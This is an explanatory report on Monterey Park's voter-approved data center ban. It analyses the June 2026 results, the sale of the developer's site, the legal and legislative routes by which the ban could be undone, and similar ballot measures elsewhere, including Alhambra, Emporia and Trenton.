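The building trades unions were the group most likely to write one. They had opposed a ban since February, and on 4 March some of their members came to City Hall in orange work vests to argue against holding a vote. "Everybody loves the juice, but they don't like how it's squeezed," a sheet metal worker told the council, according to Christopher. Union speakers objected again at the April hearing on the zoning ban. But the developer had withdrawn by then, and defeating the measure would not have brought back the construction jobs they wanted.

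California requires campaign committees that raise or spend $2,000 or more in a year to report it, so filings with the city clerk should show what the Yes campaign spent. Large spending against the measure is unlikely, because the developer had withdrawn and there was no formal opposition. The city's election budget was only for holding the vote, because state law bars cities from spending public money to campaign for a measure.

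### Would the developer's money have decided the vote?

The election did not test the February fear that the developer would outspend its opponents, because the developer stayed out of the campaign.

The size of the margin suggests that campaign spending alone would probably not have changed the result. To defeat the measure, a No campaign would have had to win over about 4,480 of the 10,321 yes voters (43%) or turn out nearly 9,000 new voters, all voting no.

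Only one side campaigned before the vote, in which 10,321 people took part. The developer could have publicized the $5 million a year for parks and libraries every week, and the unions could have supplied volunteers. Monterey Park's voters had also split closely over land use before, on Measure JJ in 2020. A well-funded No campaign would probably have made the result closer, but it would have needed an exceptional swing to win.

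After the election, Amy Wong, a co-founder of San Gabriel Valley Progressive Action, told Governing that a future council could not overturn the ban even if developers paid to help elect candidates who favored data centers. Council elections are smaller and cheaper than a citywide vote because each covers a single district. The residents who thought in February that a ballot measure was the riskier choice had not given much weight to the risk of developers funding council candidates.

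### The result

The measure was ahead from the start and gained ground as the county counted more ballots. Governing reported 86% in favor on 3 June, the day after the election. The official count in Fox Business was 88.34%. Subtracting the early count from the official one gives the ballots counted in between:

| | Yes | No | Share voting yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early count | 6,316 | 1,006 | 86.3% |
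| Ballots counted later | 4,005 | 356 | 91.8% |
| Official count | 10,321 | 1,362 | 88.3% |

The later ballots made up more than a third of the total. In California these are mostly mail ballots that arrive around election day. The people who cast them supported the ban by an even wider margin, though the totals don't show why.

A total of 11,683 people voted on the measure, about 36% of the city's 32,715 registered voters, although the registration figure may not be from election day. Overall turnout in the city was probably slightly higher, because some people leave local questions blank. About 32% of registered voters voted yes.

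Steven Kung, another co-founder of No Data Center Monterey Park, said, "We had a victory landslide." StratCap did not reply to a request for comment, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Monterey Park voters approve Measure NDC, banning power-hungry data centers* (2026).

The ban probably entered the land use element in July. California counties have 30 days to certify an election, in this case until 2 July. The council then had to declare the result at a meeting, and the measure took effect ten days after that. The wait after the election made no practical difference because the council's urgency ordinance had banned data centers since 20 April.

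### What the vote says about public opinion

The vote is strong evidence that few people in Monterey Park wanted to keep the option of a data center. Nobody organized to defend it, and only about 4% of registered voters voted no. Support for the ban also extended well beyond the activists, whose online petition had nearly 2,000 signatures from people in the city in February. More than five times as many people voted yes in June.

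But support for a ban would probably have been lower than 88% in a contested election. The ballot question listed only the benefits of a ban, every council member recommended it, and no prominent local figure spoke against it.

By June the application was no longer active, so a yes vote also did not mean rejecting a specific offer of tax revenue, construction jobs and a new park. Someone who would have hesitated to turn down $5 million a year could vote yes to keep a large industrial building out of the neighborhood.

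The result is even weaker evidence of the views of the roughly 64% of registered voters who did not vote on the measure, or of residents who could not vote. Some registered voters may have skipped the vote because the developer had already left and the result seemed certain. It would be wrong to count nonvoters as either opponents or supporters of the ban.

It is also hard to tell what the yes voters objected to. Some may have opposed data centers anywhere, while others may have been open to a small one or one far from homes. The council had dropped the one-acre threshold before the measure reached the ballot, so voters had no way to show which they preferred.

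### The site since the vote

In April the trust promised to work with the city on another use for its 33 acres, aiming to free up the capital it had invested in both sites. On 12 June it announced that it had signed a conditional agreement to sell them (DigiCo Infrastructure REIT, *DigiCo Enters Into a Conditional Agreement to Sell LAX1 and LAX2 Sites*, 2026). It did not name the buyer, but said the price was "broadly in line with the acquisition price".

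Pallisco reports in *DigiCo sells LA data centre sites* that the trust had paid US$39 million for 1977 Saturn Street and US$33.5 million for the second site. The sale price was therefore probably about US$72.5 million, close to the US$71 million at which the trust had valued the two sites in its accounts at the end of 2025. At that price, the company would recover the cost of the land but not what it had spent on architects, consultants, lawyers and publicity. The sale would also have weakened its threatened claim that a ban would take its property.

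The land might still have been worth more with permission for a data center. Pallisco reports that the trust would have had to pay the sellers another US$10 million if the development was approved. That suggests the sellers thought approval would add at least that much to the land's value, and the trust presumably expected to gain more than that.

Pallisco also describes the withdrawn plan as a 66 MW campus, while the city's study listed a maximum of 49.9 MW. If the larger figure included the second site, residents had good reason to warn in January that one data center would lead to another.

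The trust expected to complete the sale in the second half of 2026. In August it still counted the proceeds as expected income, according to Motley Fool Australia's *DigiCo Infrastructure REIT posts FY26 earnings beat, outlines expansion plans* (2026). No reports of a completed sale or a new proposal for the site had appeared by early December.

Housing is the most likely use, judging by nearby development. The Olson Company, a homebuilder, paid $24.8 million for the insurer Blue Shield's former 7.9-acre office campus elsewhere in Saturn Park, according to Works in *Olson Co. Buys Office Property in Monterey Park, California for $24.8M*. The company plans to build 159 condominiums there, including eight that double as workplaces and eight for people with very low incomes. The City of Monterey Park treated the project as exempt from environmental study in *159 unit condo development, 8 live/work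 units, 8 very low income units* (2026), a notice that the state posted on 22 June.

Olson paid about $3.1 million an acre, while the trust had paid about $2.2 million an acre for its two sites. The properties differ, but the comparison helps explain how the trust could find a buyer at its original price after the ban. At Olson's density of about 20 homes an acre, the trust's 33 acres would hold roughly 660 homes, or 13% of the 5,200 the state requires the city to plan for by 2029.

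Khara Boender of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told Governing that the ban signaled that the area was "closed for business" to data centers and other major projects. But in the three weeks after the vote, one buyer agreed to take over the data center land and another company's housing project moved forward in the same business park. Olson's plans must have been under way before the election, so they don't show that the ban attracted investment.

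A new owner's options depend partly on whether voters add housing to the land use element, as council members proposed in July. The council had to vote formally by 7 August to put that question on the November ballot, and it is unclear whether it did.

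## What could still undo the ban?

The ban, which press reports and the city's announcements call permanent, has no end date, and a later council cannot repeal it alone. Monterey Park's voters could still repeal it, a court could strike it down, and the state legislature or Congress could override it. None of this looked likely in early December 2026. The deadlines for most lawsuits had passed, and none of California's new data center laws appears to limit local bans. Repeal by the voters is legally the simplest route, but many of them would have to change their minds.

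### What "permanent" means

The City of Monterey Park had used the word "permanent" in a headline by 5 February, four months before the election. Under the more exact wording of the ballot question, the ban would continue "until ended by voters". The council used the same stock phrase in July for a hotel tax on the November ballot, according to the City of Monterey Park's *Resolution No. 2026-R45* (2026) and the papers filed with it.

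Under section 9217 of the state Elections Code, only voters can repeal or amend an ordinance that voters adopted, unless the ordinance says otherwise. The text of Measure NDC, in the City of Monterey Park's *Resolution No. 2026-R5* (2026), lets the council implement the ban but not change it. The California Supreme Court upheld a similar restriction in *DeVita v. County of Napa* (1995), where a voter-approved measure barred county supervisors for 30 years from opening most farmland to development without a public vote.

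Dave Jones, a resident who campaigned for the measure, said in April that it was needed because the council had once voted for data centers and could "just as easily vote for them again" (City Council Transcripts). A later council could still weaken the ban by interpreting its definition of a data center narrowly or by not enforcing it. Residents could ask a court to stop that.

### Repeal by the voters

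A repeal could reach the ballot in the same two ways as a ban. Three council members could place it there at least 88 days before the election. Alternatively, its supporters could collect about 3,300 signatures within 180 days, and a developer could pay for the signature gathering.

An advantage of the petition route for a developer is that it avoids environmental review. If the council sponsored the repeal, it could not reuse its argument that the measure would prevent construction. With a company waiting to build, the city might need a full environmental impact report before the vote.

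A petition to repeal the ban would have to wait for the city's next regular election, probably in November 2028, unless the council called a special election. The council could not adopt the petition itself without a vote, because section 9217 lets only voters repeal the ban.

The June result makes a repeal hard but doesn't show how a larger electorate would vote. If 70% of the city's 32,715 registered voters took part in a presidential election, about 22,900 people would vote. The 10,321 who supported the ban in June would be about 45% of them, so opponents would still have to win nearly everyone else to repeal it.

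Even if a repeal measure passed, Ordinance 2278, the council's separate zoning ban, would remain unless the measure also removed it. Before a developer could build a data center, the council or the voters would also have to add data centers back to the zoning code, and the developer would need its project approvals.

Voters could also end the ban without a campaign about data centers. Measure JJ, which contains the present land use element, runs until 2040. When the city asks voters to replace that measure, the ban will probably lapse unless the new version includes it. Smaller amendments, such as the housing measure that council members supported in July, are less risky because they can leave the ban in place.

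### Deadlines for lawsuits

California sets short deadlines for challenging land use rules. Under section 65009 of the Government Code, anyone challenging a general plan amendment or zoning ordinance must sue and serve the city within 90 days of the decision. A suit over a lack of environmental review must usually be filed within 35 days after the city files a notice of exemption.

The 90 days normally run from the decision, not from the date a rule takes effect. The table gives both dates where they differ, because a challenger might argue for the later one. The council probably declared the June result at its meeting on 1 July or 15 July, so Measure NDC probably took effect on 11 or 25 July.

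| Challenge | Starting date | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental review of Measure NDC | Notice filed 10 March | 14 April 2026 |
| Environmental review of Ordinances 2278 and 2279 | Notice filed 8 May | 12 June 2026 |
| Urgency ordinance | Adopted 20 April | 20 July 2026 (day 90 was a Sunday) |
| Ordinance 2278 | Adopted 6 May; in effect 5 June | 4 August or 3 September 2026 |
| Ordinance 2279 | Adopted 6 May; in effect with Measure NDC | 4 August or October 2026 |
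| Measure NDC | Vote on 2 June; in effect in July | 31 August or October 2026 |

All these dates have passed. The deadline for the measure is the least certain, because section 65009 refers to decisions of a "legislative body" and a challenger could argue that a public vote isn't such a decision. General deadlines of three or four years might then apply. The city would reply that the council wrote the measure, put it on the ballot and declared the result.

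The ballot question's one-sided wording probably no longer threatens the ban. State law lets voters challenge ballot materials before the city prints them, but after an election, courts rarely overturn a result over wording unless it seriously misled people about what they were voting on.

### Claims that could still come

A company could get a new chance to sue by applying to build a data center. In *Travis v. County of Santa Cruz* (2004), a homeowner objected to conditions on a permit for a second home on his lot. The California Supreme Court let him challenge the ordinance that required them, even though it was years old, because he had sued within 90 days of the permit decision. If Monterey Park refused a data center application in 2030, the applicant could try the same kind of challenge.

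Owners in California also have longer to bring federal constitutional claims against a city, generally two years. A claim that the ban was unconstitutional from the start would expire between April and July 2028, depending on which of the city's rules the owner challenged. An owner who applied and was refused might have two years from the refusal. The developer's arguments were mostly weak. A new owner who bought the land knowing about the ban would find it harder to show that the city had upset a reasonable expectation.

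Even a successful claim might not end the ban. If a judge found that the ban had taken someone's property, the usual remedy would be money. Under Measure NDC, if the ban is invalid for one person, it still applies to everyone else. If a court struck down the whole measure, the city's earlier rules would stay in force, including the council's zoning ban.

### How the state could override the ban

The California constitution lets cities make local laws only if they do not conflict with the state's general laws. That limit applies to laws passed by voters as well as by councils, so the legislature could end Monterey Park's ban without the city's consent by passing a general law that conflicts with it.

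The state legislature has repeatedly overridden local rules on housing. State law requires cities to approve small backyard homes that meet fixed standards, and it lets some apartment projects skip discretionary review. The Housing Crisis Act of 2019 restricts the power of many cities to reduce the amount of housing their zoning allows. The legislature applied that restriction to a city's voters too, so that opponents could not get around it with an initiative.

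Courts can also block a ballot measure years after voters pass it. In 1996 voters in Pleasanton, near San Francisco, capped the number of homes at 29,000. State housing targets later required more homes than the cap allowed. An appeals court let a lawsuit over the cap go ahead in 2008, and in 2010 a judge ordered the city to stop enforcing it.

The legislature would probably have to be just as direct about data centers. In *City of Riverside v. Inland Empire Patients Health and Wellness Center* (2013), the California Supreme Court upheld a city's zoning ban on medical marijuana dispensaries. State law exempted dispensaries from some criminal and nuisance penalties, but that did not oblige cities to allow them. By the same reasoning, state rules on how data centers operate would not give anyone a right to open one in Monterey Park.

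An existing state power comes closer to undoing the ban. The California Energy Commission licenses power plants of 50 MW or more that burn fuel, and it applies this rule to large groups of data center generators. It can sometimes approve a plant that local law prohibits. The Saturn Street project's stated maximum was one kilowatt below 50 MW. A larger project might get a state license for its generators, but the commission does not license data centers, so the city's ban would still apply to the building.

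### The 2026 state bills

Sasha Renée Pérez, the state senator who represents Monterey Park, introduced SB 978 on 4 February, the same day Henry Lo asked the council to consider supporting it. Her office's announcement, *Senator Pérez introduces legislation to protect communities*, mentions the city by name. The bill would have banned diesel backup generators, made data centers pay in advance for the transmission upgrades they needed, and set wage and training standards for construction workers on the largest projects.

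SB 978's diesel ban would have dealt with the most serious open question about the Saturn Street project. The bill's special electricity rates would not have covered the project, because they started at 75 MW, according to the Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *SB 978* (2026). By May the bill's title mentioned only labor and electricity rates, according to LegiScan's *CA SB978* (2026), so the diesel ban may already have been removed. The California Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) held the bill on 14 May, which stopped it for the year before it reached Governor Gavin Newsom.

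Seven other bills did, and Newsom signed them all on 21 September. A year earlier he had vetoed a bill that would have made data centers disclose their water use (Maxwell, 2026, *Newsom Signs Seven New Laws Regulating Data Centers Amid Statewide Backlash*). LAist's *Newsom clamps down on California data centers* (2026) linked his change of position to growing public opposition.

| Bill | Main effect | Outcome |
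|---|---|---|
| SB 978 | Clean backup power, labor standards, special rates from 75 MW | Held in committee |
| SB 886, SB 1168 and AB 2383 | State regulators must set rates that make data centers pay for grid connections and upgrades | Signed |
| AB 1577 | Data centers must report on their use of resources | Signed |
| AB 2469 | Cities may not approve a data center until the developer discloses its projected water use | Signed |
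| AB 2619 | Data centers must report where their water comes from and how much they use | Signed |
| SB 887 | Ends blanket exemptions from environmental review, with faster review for efficient projects | Signed |

As of June, AB 1577 would have required monthly reports to a state commission on water and fuel use, according to GovTech. If the final law kept that requirement, the commission will learn how much diesel fuel backup generators burn, which Monterey Park's study left uncertain. AB 2469 also makes developers pay the full cost of any new pipes, treatment or storage their projects need, LAist reported when the legislature passed it.

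As Maxwell describes them, none of the seven laws stops a city from banning data centers. AB 2469 limits a city's power to approve a project, but not its power to refuse one. SB 887 can shorten the environmental review of an efficient project but doesn't guarantee its approval. Lawmakers also avoided a statewide moratorium when they agreed on the electricity bills with Newsom in August, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

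The new laws weaken one argument for local bans. If regulators make data centers pay their full share of grid costs, residents have less reason to worry about higher electric bills. The laws do much less about noise or diesel exhaust near homes.

State policy could change under a new governor, since 2026 was Newsom's last year in office (CalMatters, *What bills did Gavin Newsom sign into law — or veto*, 2026). But a new governor would have little to gain from forcing data centers on cities. In a July poll by the Public Policy Institute of California, 73% of respondents did not want a data center in their community (Golden State, *Regulate data centers?*, 2026).

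### What the federal government could do

Congress could probably override local bans under its power to regulate interstate commerce, because data centers serve customers across state lines. In Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026), Christian Britschgi, who writes about zoning for the libertarian magazine, cited the Telecommunications Act of 1996 as a precedent.

That law leaves decisions about cell towers with local governments but limits their reasons for refusing. A city may not prohibit wireless service, and it may not reject a tower because of radio emissions that meet federal standards. It must also decide within a reasonable time and explain a refusal in writing. Under a similar law for data centers, Monterey Park could not ban them citywide, but it could still reject a particular one for a good local reason.

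To override the ban, Congress would have to give companies a federal right to build data centers, which they could then enforce in court. It could not order the city council to issue permits. In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), the US Supreme Court confirmed that Congress may regulate private parties but may not give orders to state legislatures, and the same principle protects cities.

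The federal actions of 2025 and 2026 stop well short of that:

- **July 2025 executive order:** President Donald Trump told federal agencies to speed up their own permits for data centers and to offer federal land for them. The order covers projects that need more than 100 MW, twice the size of the one in Monterey Park. It does not change local zoning, and a president generally cannot do that without authority from Congress.
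- **December 2025 executive order:** Trump asked advisers to draft a law overriding state rules on artificial intelligence. The order told them not to propose overriding state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms.
- **Senator Tom Cotton's bill:** Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, proposed lighter federal regulation of data centers that supply their own power. It was still only a proposal when Britschgi wrote in September. The Monterey Park project would have drawn its power from Southern California Edison, so it would not have fit the bill's purpose anyway.

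On 31 August, Trump wrote that communities rejecting data centers would "end up being backwards and poor", Britschgi reported. The dispute continued into late November, when Goldwasser (2026), in *San Diego cities push back on data centers*, cited a political science professor's view that local action "can only go so far". That is legally true, but nobody had yet used federal power to stop a local ban.

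### Should anyone override it?

The argument for overriding local bans comes from housing policy. According to Britschgi, local governments have stronger reasons to oppose new construction, while state lawmakers are more inclined to support growth. The neighbors of a data center live with its noise and generators, but its customers may be anywhere in the country, so each city can have good reasons to refuse even if the country ends up with too few data centers or has to build them in worse places. Data center supporters in Washington add that the United States needs the computing power to stay ahead in artificial intelligence. Britschgi doubts that states will step in, because data centers have become so unpopular.

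Local Progress, a network of local elected officials, makes the opposite case in *No Buildout For Billionaires* (2026). It argues that technology companies count on getting projects approved before communities can assess the risks and promised benefits, and that residents then live with the pollution and the strain on water and power while the companies keep the profits. In its view, the power to refuse or delay a project is what makes companies disclose their plans and offer better terms.

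Monterey Park's experience gives this some support, because the developer agreed to a fuller environmental study only after residents objected. But that is a better argument for letting a city refuse a particular project than for letting it ban all data centers, even small, quiet ones.

The national argument is weak for a single 50 MW building in a dense suburb. California has nearly 300 data centers and another 54 planned, according to a Pew Research Center analysis that Maxwell cites, so one city's refusal barely affects the supply of computing. Congress would have a stronger reason to step in if most places with good power connections adopted similar bans.

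## Was this the first such vote, and who followed?

Monterey Park appears to have been the first US city whose voters approved a citywide ban on data centers. Other places had already restricted them, and at least one had held a vote about them earlier in 2026. Five months after Measure NDC passed, voters elsewhere approved five more full bans and 12 partial ones. The vote in neighboring Alhambra was clearly linked to the Monterey Park campaign. The votes in Ohio and Kansas seem to have come from local disputes and, in Ohio, a statewide campaign.

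### First at what?

The Los Angeles Times story in Governing said the June measure appeared to be the country's first data center ban enacted by voters. *Monterey Park votes to permanently ban data centers* (Brown, 2026) made a stronger claim, calling it the first permanent ban in the country.

Brown's version is doubtful, because a council's zoning ban usually has no end date either. Monterey Park's council had passed one in April, and Governing reported that Alhambra's council had recently done the same. Measure NDC was new in that a council could not repeal it.

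Much of the confusion comes from treating several kinds of restriction as one:

| Kind of restriction | Example | Who decided | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | Montebello, El Monte and Baldwin Park, California | Council | Stops projects temporarily |
| Council ban | Alhambra, California | Council | Bans data centers until a council changes its mind |
| Limit on subsidies | Port Washington, Wisconsin | Voters | Requires a public vote on large tax districts |
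| Referendum on one site | Augusta Township, Michigan | Voters | Upholds or cancels one rezoning |
| Citywide ban by voters | Monterey Park | Voters | Bans data centers until voters change their minds |

Port Washington held the first data center vote of 2026, according to *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (Krawczyk, 2026). Reacting to construction they didn't want, residents voted 2,710 to 1,371 to make the city ask them before creating any tax incremental district with projected costs above $10 million. In such a district, a city uses the extra property tax from new development to pay for things like roads and pipes. The measure covers any large project, but a data center that doesn't need a district can still go ahead.

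In April, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed five local votes, including Port Washington's. Augusta Township's vote was about farmland the township had rezoned for one data center. Janesville, Wisconsin, and Boulder City, Nevada, were each to vote on a particular piece of land. Only Monterey Park's measure would ban data centers citywide.

The "first" claim could still be wrong. Ballotpedia's list covers only 2026, and voters in parts of New England pass local laws at town meetings, so a small town could have banned data centers earlier without attracting national attention.

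### The votes of 3 November

Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counted 41 local measures in ten states on 3 November for Ballotpedia. Voters favored limits in 40 of them:

| Type of measure | Number | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Approved |
| Partial ban | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | Approved |
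| Public vote required for large projects | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin | Approved |
| New zoning rules | 2 | Ohio | Approved |
| Financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Ohio | Approved |
| Advisory vote against data centers | 2 | Illinois | Approved |
| Advisory vote for data centers | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | Defeated |
| Permission to use particular land | 5 | Ohio (4), Nevada | Defeated |
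| Terms for one project | 1 | Ohio | Defeated |
| Extra review of large developments | 1 | North Dakota | Defeated |

Of the 41 measures, 21 were in Ohio, few were full bans like Monterey Park's, and nine were only advisory. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) therefore overstates the results when it says that every place but one either banned data centers or halted all planned ones. Perry, Ohio, for example, only required financial guarantees from developers who want certain tax incentives.

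There were also more measures than disputes. Four of Ohio's measures were about parcels in Wilmington that a developer wanted for a single $6 billion data center. In Ashville, Ohio, voters rejected a summary of terms for negotiations with EdgeConneX. The company planned two data center buildings and a gas-fired power plant on the same property, according to the Supreme Court of Ohio (2026). The vote did not ban data centers from the rest of the village.

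Voters in other cities kept the final decision on large projects for themselves. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that would use more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts (MW) of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Janesville requires one for any project above $450 million on the site of a former General Motors plant. In February the city council was considering an $8 billion, 800 MW data center campus there, according to Ballotpedia (2026).

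The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people near Fargo. About 75% of voters there rejected limits on large industrial developments such as data centers, according to a Fortune report quoted in Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026). Fortune counted 45 measures nationwide rather than 41, but it also found only one result that favored data centers.

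The 40 results are not a fair sample of American towns. Mahoney reported that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, so most of these votes took place where opponents had already organized. Towns that welcome data centers have little reason to vote on banning them.

Clarksville, Arkansas, was also due to vote in December on two referendums about bonds for data centers, and Mandan, North Dakota, was due to vote that month on an initiative to ban data centers.

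### Four bans compared

Alhambra, Emporia and Trenton show how much these bans can differ, even when news reports describe them in similar terms:

| | Monterey Park | Alhambra, California | Emporia, Kansas | Trenton, Ohio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposed it | Council | Council | Residents | Residents |
| Type of law | Land use element | Ordinance | Ordinance | City charter |
| What it bans | All data centers | All data centers, except those that only support another business on the site | Those that need more than 10 MW or 100,000 gallons of water a day | Those that need more than 25 MW |
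| Result | 88% yes | Almost certainly passed | Probably passed | About 80% yes, unofficially |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Council's earlier ban in force | Suspended by a court when last reported | Under challenge in federal court |

The Saturn Street project, at 49.9 MW, would have been illegal under any of the four. Monterey Park's council deliberately banned small data centers too, but one of about 6 MW would be legal in Trenton, and in Emporia if it used little water.

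### Alhambra

On 27 July, Alhambra's city council voted 5 to 0 to put a measure on the November ballot that would lock in the city's existing data center ban. Bot Mutiny's blog post *Alhambra and Emporia Put Data Center Bans on the November 3 Ballot* (2026) quotes the city's resolution, which describes the measure as an ordinance "affirming the Council adopted ban" and prohibiting data centers "in all zones of the City".

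The main purpose of Measure NDC was to prevent changes to the ban without voters' consent, and the five council members wrote in their ballot argument that it would do so.

LAist's *Alhambra adds measure seeking to ban data centers to November ballot* reports instead that the council had banned data centers only in office and industrial zones, and that the measure would extend the ban to the whole city. The difference is probably small in practice, since few developers would try to build a data center among houses or shops.

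Alhambra's definition is clearer than Monterey Park's about which facilities it excludes. It covers facilities used "primarily" for handling electronic data and exempts those that are incidental to another business and support only its on-site operations. Monterey Park's voters approved a measure without this exception, and the council had to add one by ordinance.

Bonatesta's count includes one full ban in California, which is almost certainly Alhambra's. If so, the ordinance should take effect in December, after the county certifies the election and the council declares the result. The council's own ban applies in the meantime.

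### Emporia

Emporia's residents forced a vote that may have no legal effect. They filed a petition on 14 July for an ordinance against "High Impact Data Centers", and a week later the county confirmed they had enough signatures. The city then asked a county court whether residents could propose such a law.

The city argued that the ordinance was administrative, not legislative. In Kansas, as in many states, residents can use an initiative to make general laws but not to make a city's day-to-day decisions. The line between the two is often unclear in zoning.

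On 20 August the court told the city to hold the vote but suspended any legal effect of the ordinance "regardless of the election outcome", according to the city resolution that Bot Mutiny quotes. The order lasts until the court decides the case or changes the order. This let residents vote on time without the court first deciding whether they had the right to. If the city wins, the result will only be a statement of opinion.

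All three Kansas measures in Bonatesta's count passed, and Emporia's was probably one of them. Another was in Ottawa, where voters approved a ten-year ban on hyperscale (very large) data centers, according to *Ottawa, Kansas Against Data Center* (Tony's Kansas City, 2026). Unlike Monterey Park's ban, Ottawa's will expire unless renewed.

An Emporia city commissioner sued two of the people who had circulated the petition, seeking to block a separate petition to recall the commissioner, according to Kansas Press Association's *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities* (2026).

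### Trenton

Trenton, a small city in southwestern Ohio, had the hardest fight to get a ban on the ballot and now has the most serious lawsuit over one. The real estate company Prologis was already building one large project there, and Amazon was planning another.

Trenton's city attorney told a local newspaper that a public vote on an administrative decision, such as letting a data center come to the city, was "highly unlikely", according to Journal-News' *Could a data center in Trenton be put to a public vote?*. Residents needed something they could legally vote on, so they proposed an amendment to the city charter and filed their petition on 8 July.

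The county found 336 valid signatures. The council and residents agreed that 10% of voters had to sign, but disagreed about which voters to count. The council counted all 8,197 registered voters, so it required 820 signatures. Residents counted only the 1,277 people who had voted in the last city election, so by their calculation they needed 128.

On 1 September the Supreme Court of Ohio decided the question in the residents' favor in *State ex rel. Blankenship v. Trenton City Council* (2026). The state constitution bases the requirement on votes cast, and the court had said so in earlier cases. It found that the council had "disregarded applicable law". All seven justices agreed with the result. The company building the Prologis project had joined the case on the council's side, and the Ohio Chamber of Commerce had filed a brief supporting it.

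This rule makes petitions much easier in Ohio than in California, where residents usually need signatures from 10% of registered voters. Trenton's 336 signatures would have been far too few under that standard.

The council, not the court, set the election date. Ohio's constitution required a special election between 60 and 120 days after the council acted. The council acted on 3 September, 61 days before the general election, and put the special election on the general election date after county prosecutors confirmed that this was legal, according to WVXU's *Proposed Trenton data center ban will be on Nov. 3 ballot* (2026).

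Trenton voters passed the amendment, Issue 17, by 80% to 20% (Knobel, 2026, *Trenton voters approve Issue 17, limiting new data centers to 25 megawatts*). *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (Nissley, 2026) reported that night that the amendment blocked the city's plan to annex 600 acres for Amazon's project.

Its effect on the Prologis project is much less certain. The building would cover nearly a million square feet and need 250 MW, ten times the new limit and five times what the Saturn Street project needs. On 12 November Prologis sued the city in federal court. The company argues that the amendment is unconstitutional and cannot apply to a "vested, permitted and substantially constructed project" (Giella, 2026, *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*).

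Monterey Park's developer could not have made that argument, because it had no permit and had built nothing. Prologis, by contrast, says it had the city's approval and spent heavily because of it. If that is true, Prologis has a good chance of finishing its building. Even Barry Blankenship, who led the residents' campaign, said in July that the amendment would not stop the data center under construction, according to WYSU's *Trenton residents seek to put data center ban on November ballot* (2026).

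After the vote, lawyers for Trenton taxpayers disputed the company's claims (Nissley (2026), in *Developer sues Trenton over voter-approved data center ban*). On 19 November a group of residents asked to join the case. Their lawyers argued that the city and Prologis were opponents only "on paper" and wanted the same result (Nissley (2026), in *Trenton residents intervene to protect voter-approved data center ban after developer's challenge*).

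The residents have reason to worry, since the council tried to keep the measure off the ballot. A judge could exempt the Prologis project and leave the ban in place for later projects, but if the city defends the amendment halfheartedly, it could lose the whole ban. Monterey Park avoided this problem because its council wrote the measure and all five members campaigned for it.

### Did these places copy Monterey Park?

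The evidence is strongest for Alhambra, where San Gabriel Valley Progressive Action, the group that backed the Monterey Park campaign, was also active. Its organizer Andrew Yip told the Alhambra council in July that the name "Measure NDC", short for "No Data Center", had left some data center opponents unsure how to vote. LAist reported that he suggested using "BAN" instead so that people would know to vote yes.

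Alhambra's campaigners were therefore learning from Monterey Park's mistakes as well as its success. But Alhambra's council wrote its own definition and put the ban in an ordinance rather than the general plan.

Trenton's measure was more likely modeled on a proposed amendment to Ohio's constitution than on Monterey Park's measure. The amendment would ban data centers above 25 MW statewide, according to Ballotpedia's *Ohio Prohibition of Data Center Construction Amendment (2026)*, and Trenton's measure has the same limit. Ohio's attorney general cleared the amendment for signature gathering on 26 March, more than two months before Monterey Park voted, and Trenton residents collected signatures for it in the spring.

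The state campaign needed 413,487 signatures by 1 July. On 22 June it announced that it would aim for the 2027 ballot instead, according to Ballotpedia's *Massachusetts initiative would require local voter approval* (2026). Trenton's residents filed their local petition 16 days later, perhaps because they didn't want to wait for the state vote, though the dates alone don't prove this.

The only evidence linking Emporia's petition to Monterey Park's vote is the timing. Residents were preparing to circulate it on 23 June, three weeks after the vote. Their ordinance uses a different name for data centers and sets size and water limits, none of which comes from Measure NDC.

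Before anyone could have copied Monterey Park, opponents of data centers in other states were already trying to force public votes. On 4 February, the same day as the Monterey Park council's hearing, the town clerk of Marana, Arizona, confirmed receiving about 2,800 signatures for a referendum on a 600-acre data center campus. By early April residents had also filed petitions in Maryland, Michigan, Missouri and Ohio.

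Many of these early petitions failed for procedural reasons. Marana's clerk rejected the signatures because the petitions did not include legal descriptions of the land. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not hold a referendum on a data center's tax incentives. In Joplin, Missouri, organizers collected about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed. Mason, Michigan, repealed the ordinance that residents were challenging, which canceled the vote and left the council free to pass the ordinance again.

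Monterey Park's example was therefore easiest to follow where a council was willing to sponsor the measure. Where the council wanted a data center, residents needed another way to oppose it, as those in Trenton did. The June vote may still have encouraged them by showing how large a margin a ban could win by, but no Ohio or Kansas organizer is on record calling it a model.

### What national polls say

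Opposition to data centers was common beyond Monterey Park. In a March 2026 Gallup poll, a significant majority of Americans opposed data centers near their homes, Brown reported. In NBC's exit polls in November, about 76% of voters said they would oppose new ones in their communities, according to Inland News Today's *Data centers were on the ballot across the nation. They got crushed* (2026). In July, 73% of Californians gave a similar answer.

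It is also close to the share of votes against data centers in November's measures, which Mahoney put at 77%. Opponents chose most of the places that voted, so a much higher share would not have been surprising. The similarity suggests that their victories did not depend on finding unusually hostile towns.

Support for bans was higher still in Monterey Park and Trenton, at 88% and 80%. Both cities had faced actual projects, and Monterey Park's measure had no organized opposition.

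These polls asked about people's own communities. Someone can oppose a data center nearby and still want the country to build more of them, so the results don't show that most Americans would support a national ban.

NBC also found that 56% of voters considered the issue a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress. The Kansas Press Association's opinion piece says the issue was data centers, but Inland News Today says it was "AI and data centers," so some of those voters may have been thinking about jobs or chatbots instead.

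However, voters in at least two communities, in Ohio and Oklahoma, recalled their mayors over disputes about proposed data centers.

### Who counts blocked projects?

The tallies kept by Ballotpedia and the website Data Centers on the Ballot count only public votes, so they leave out much of what local governments have done to restrict data centers, such as the moratoriums that councils adopted in Montebello, El Monte and Baldwin Park.

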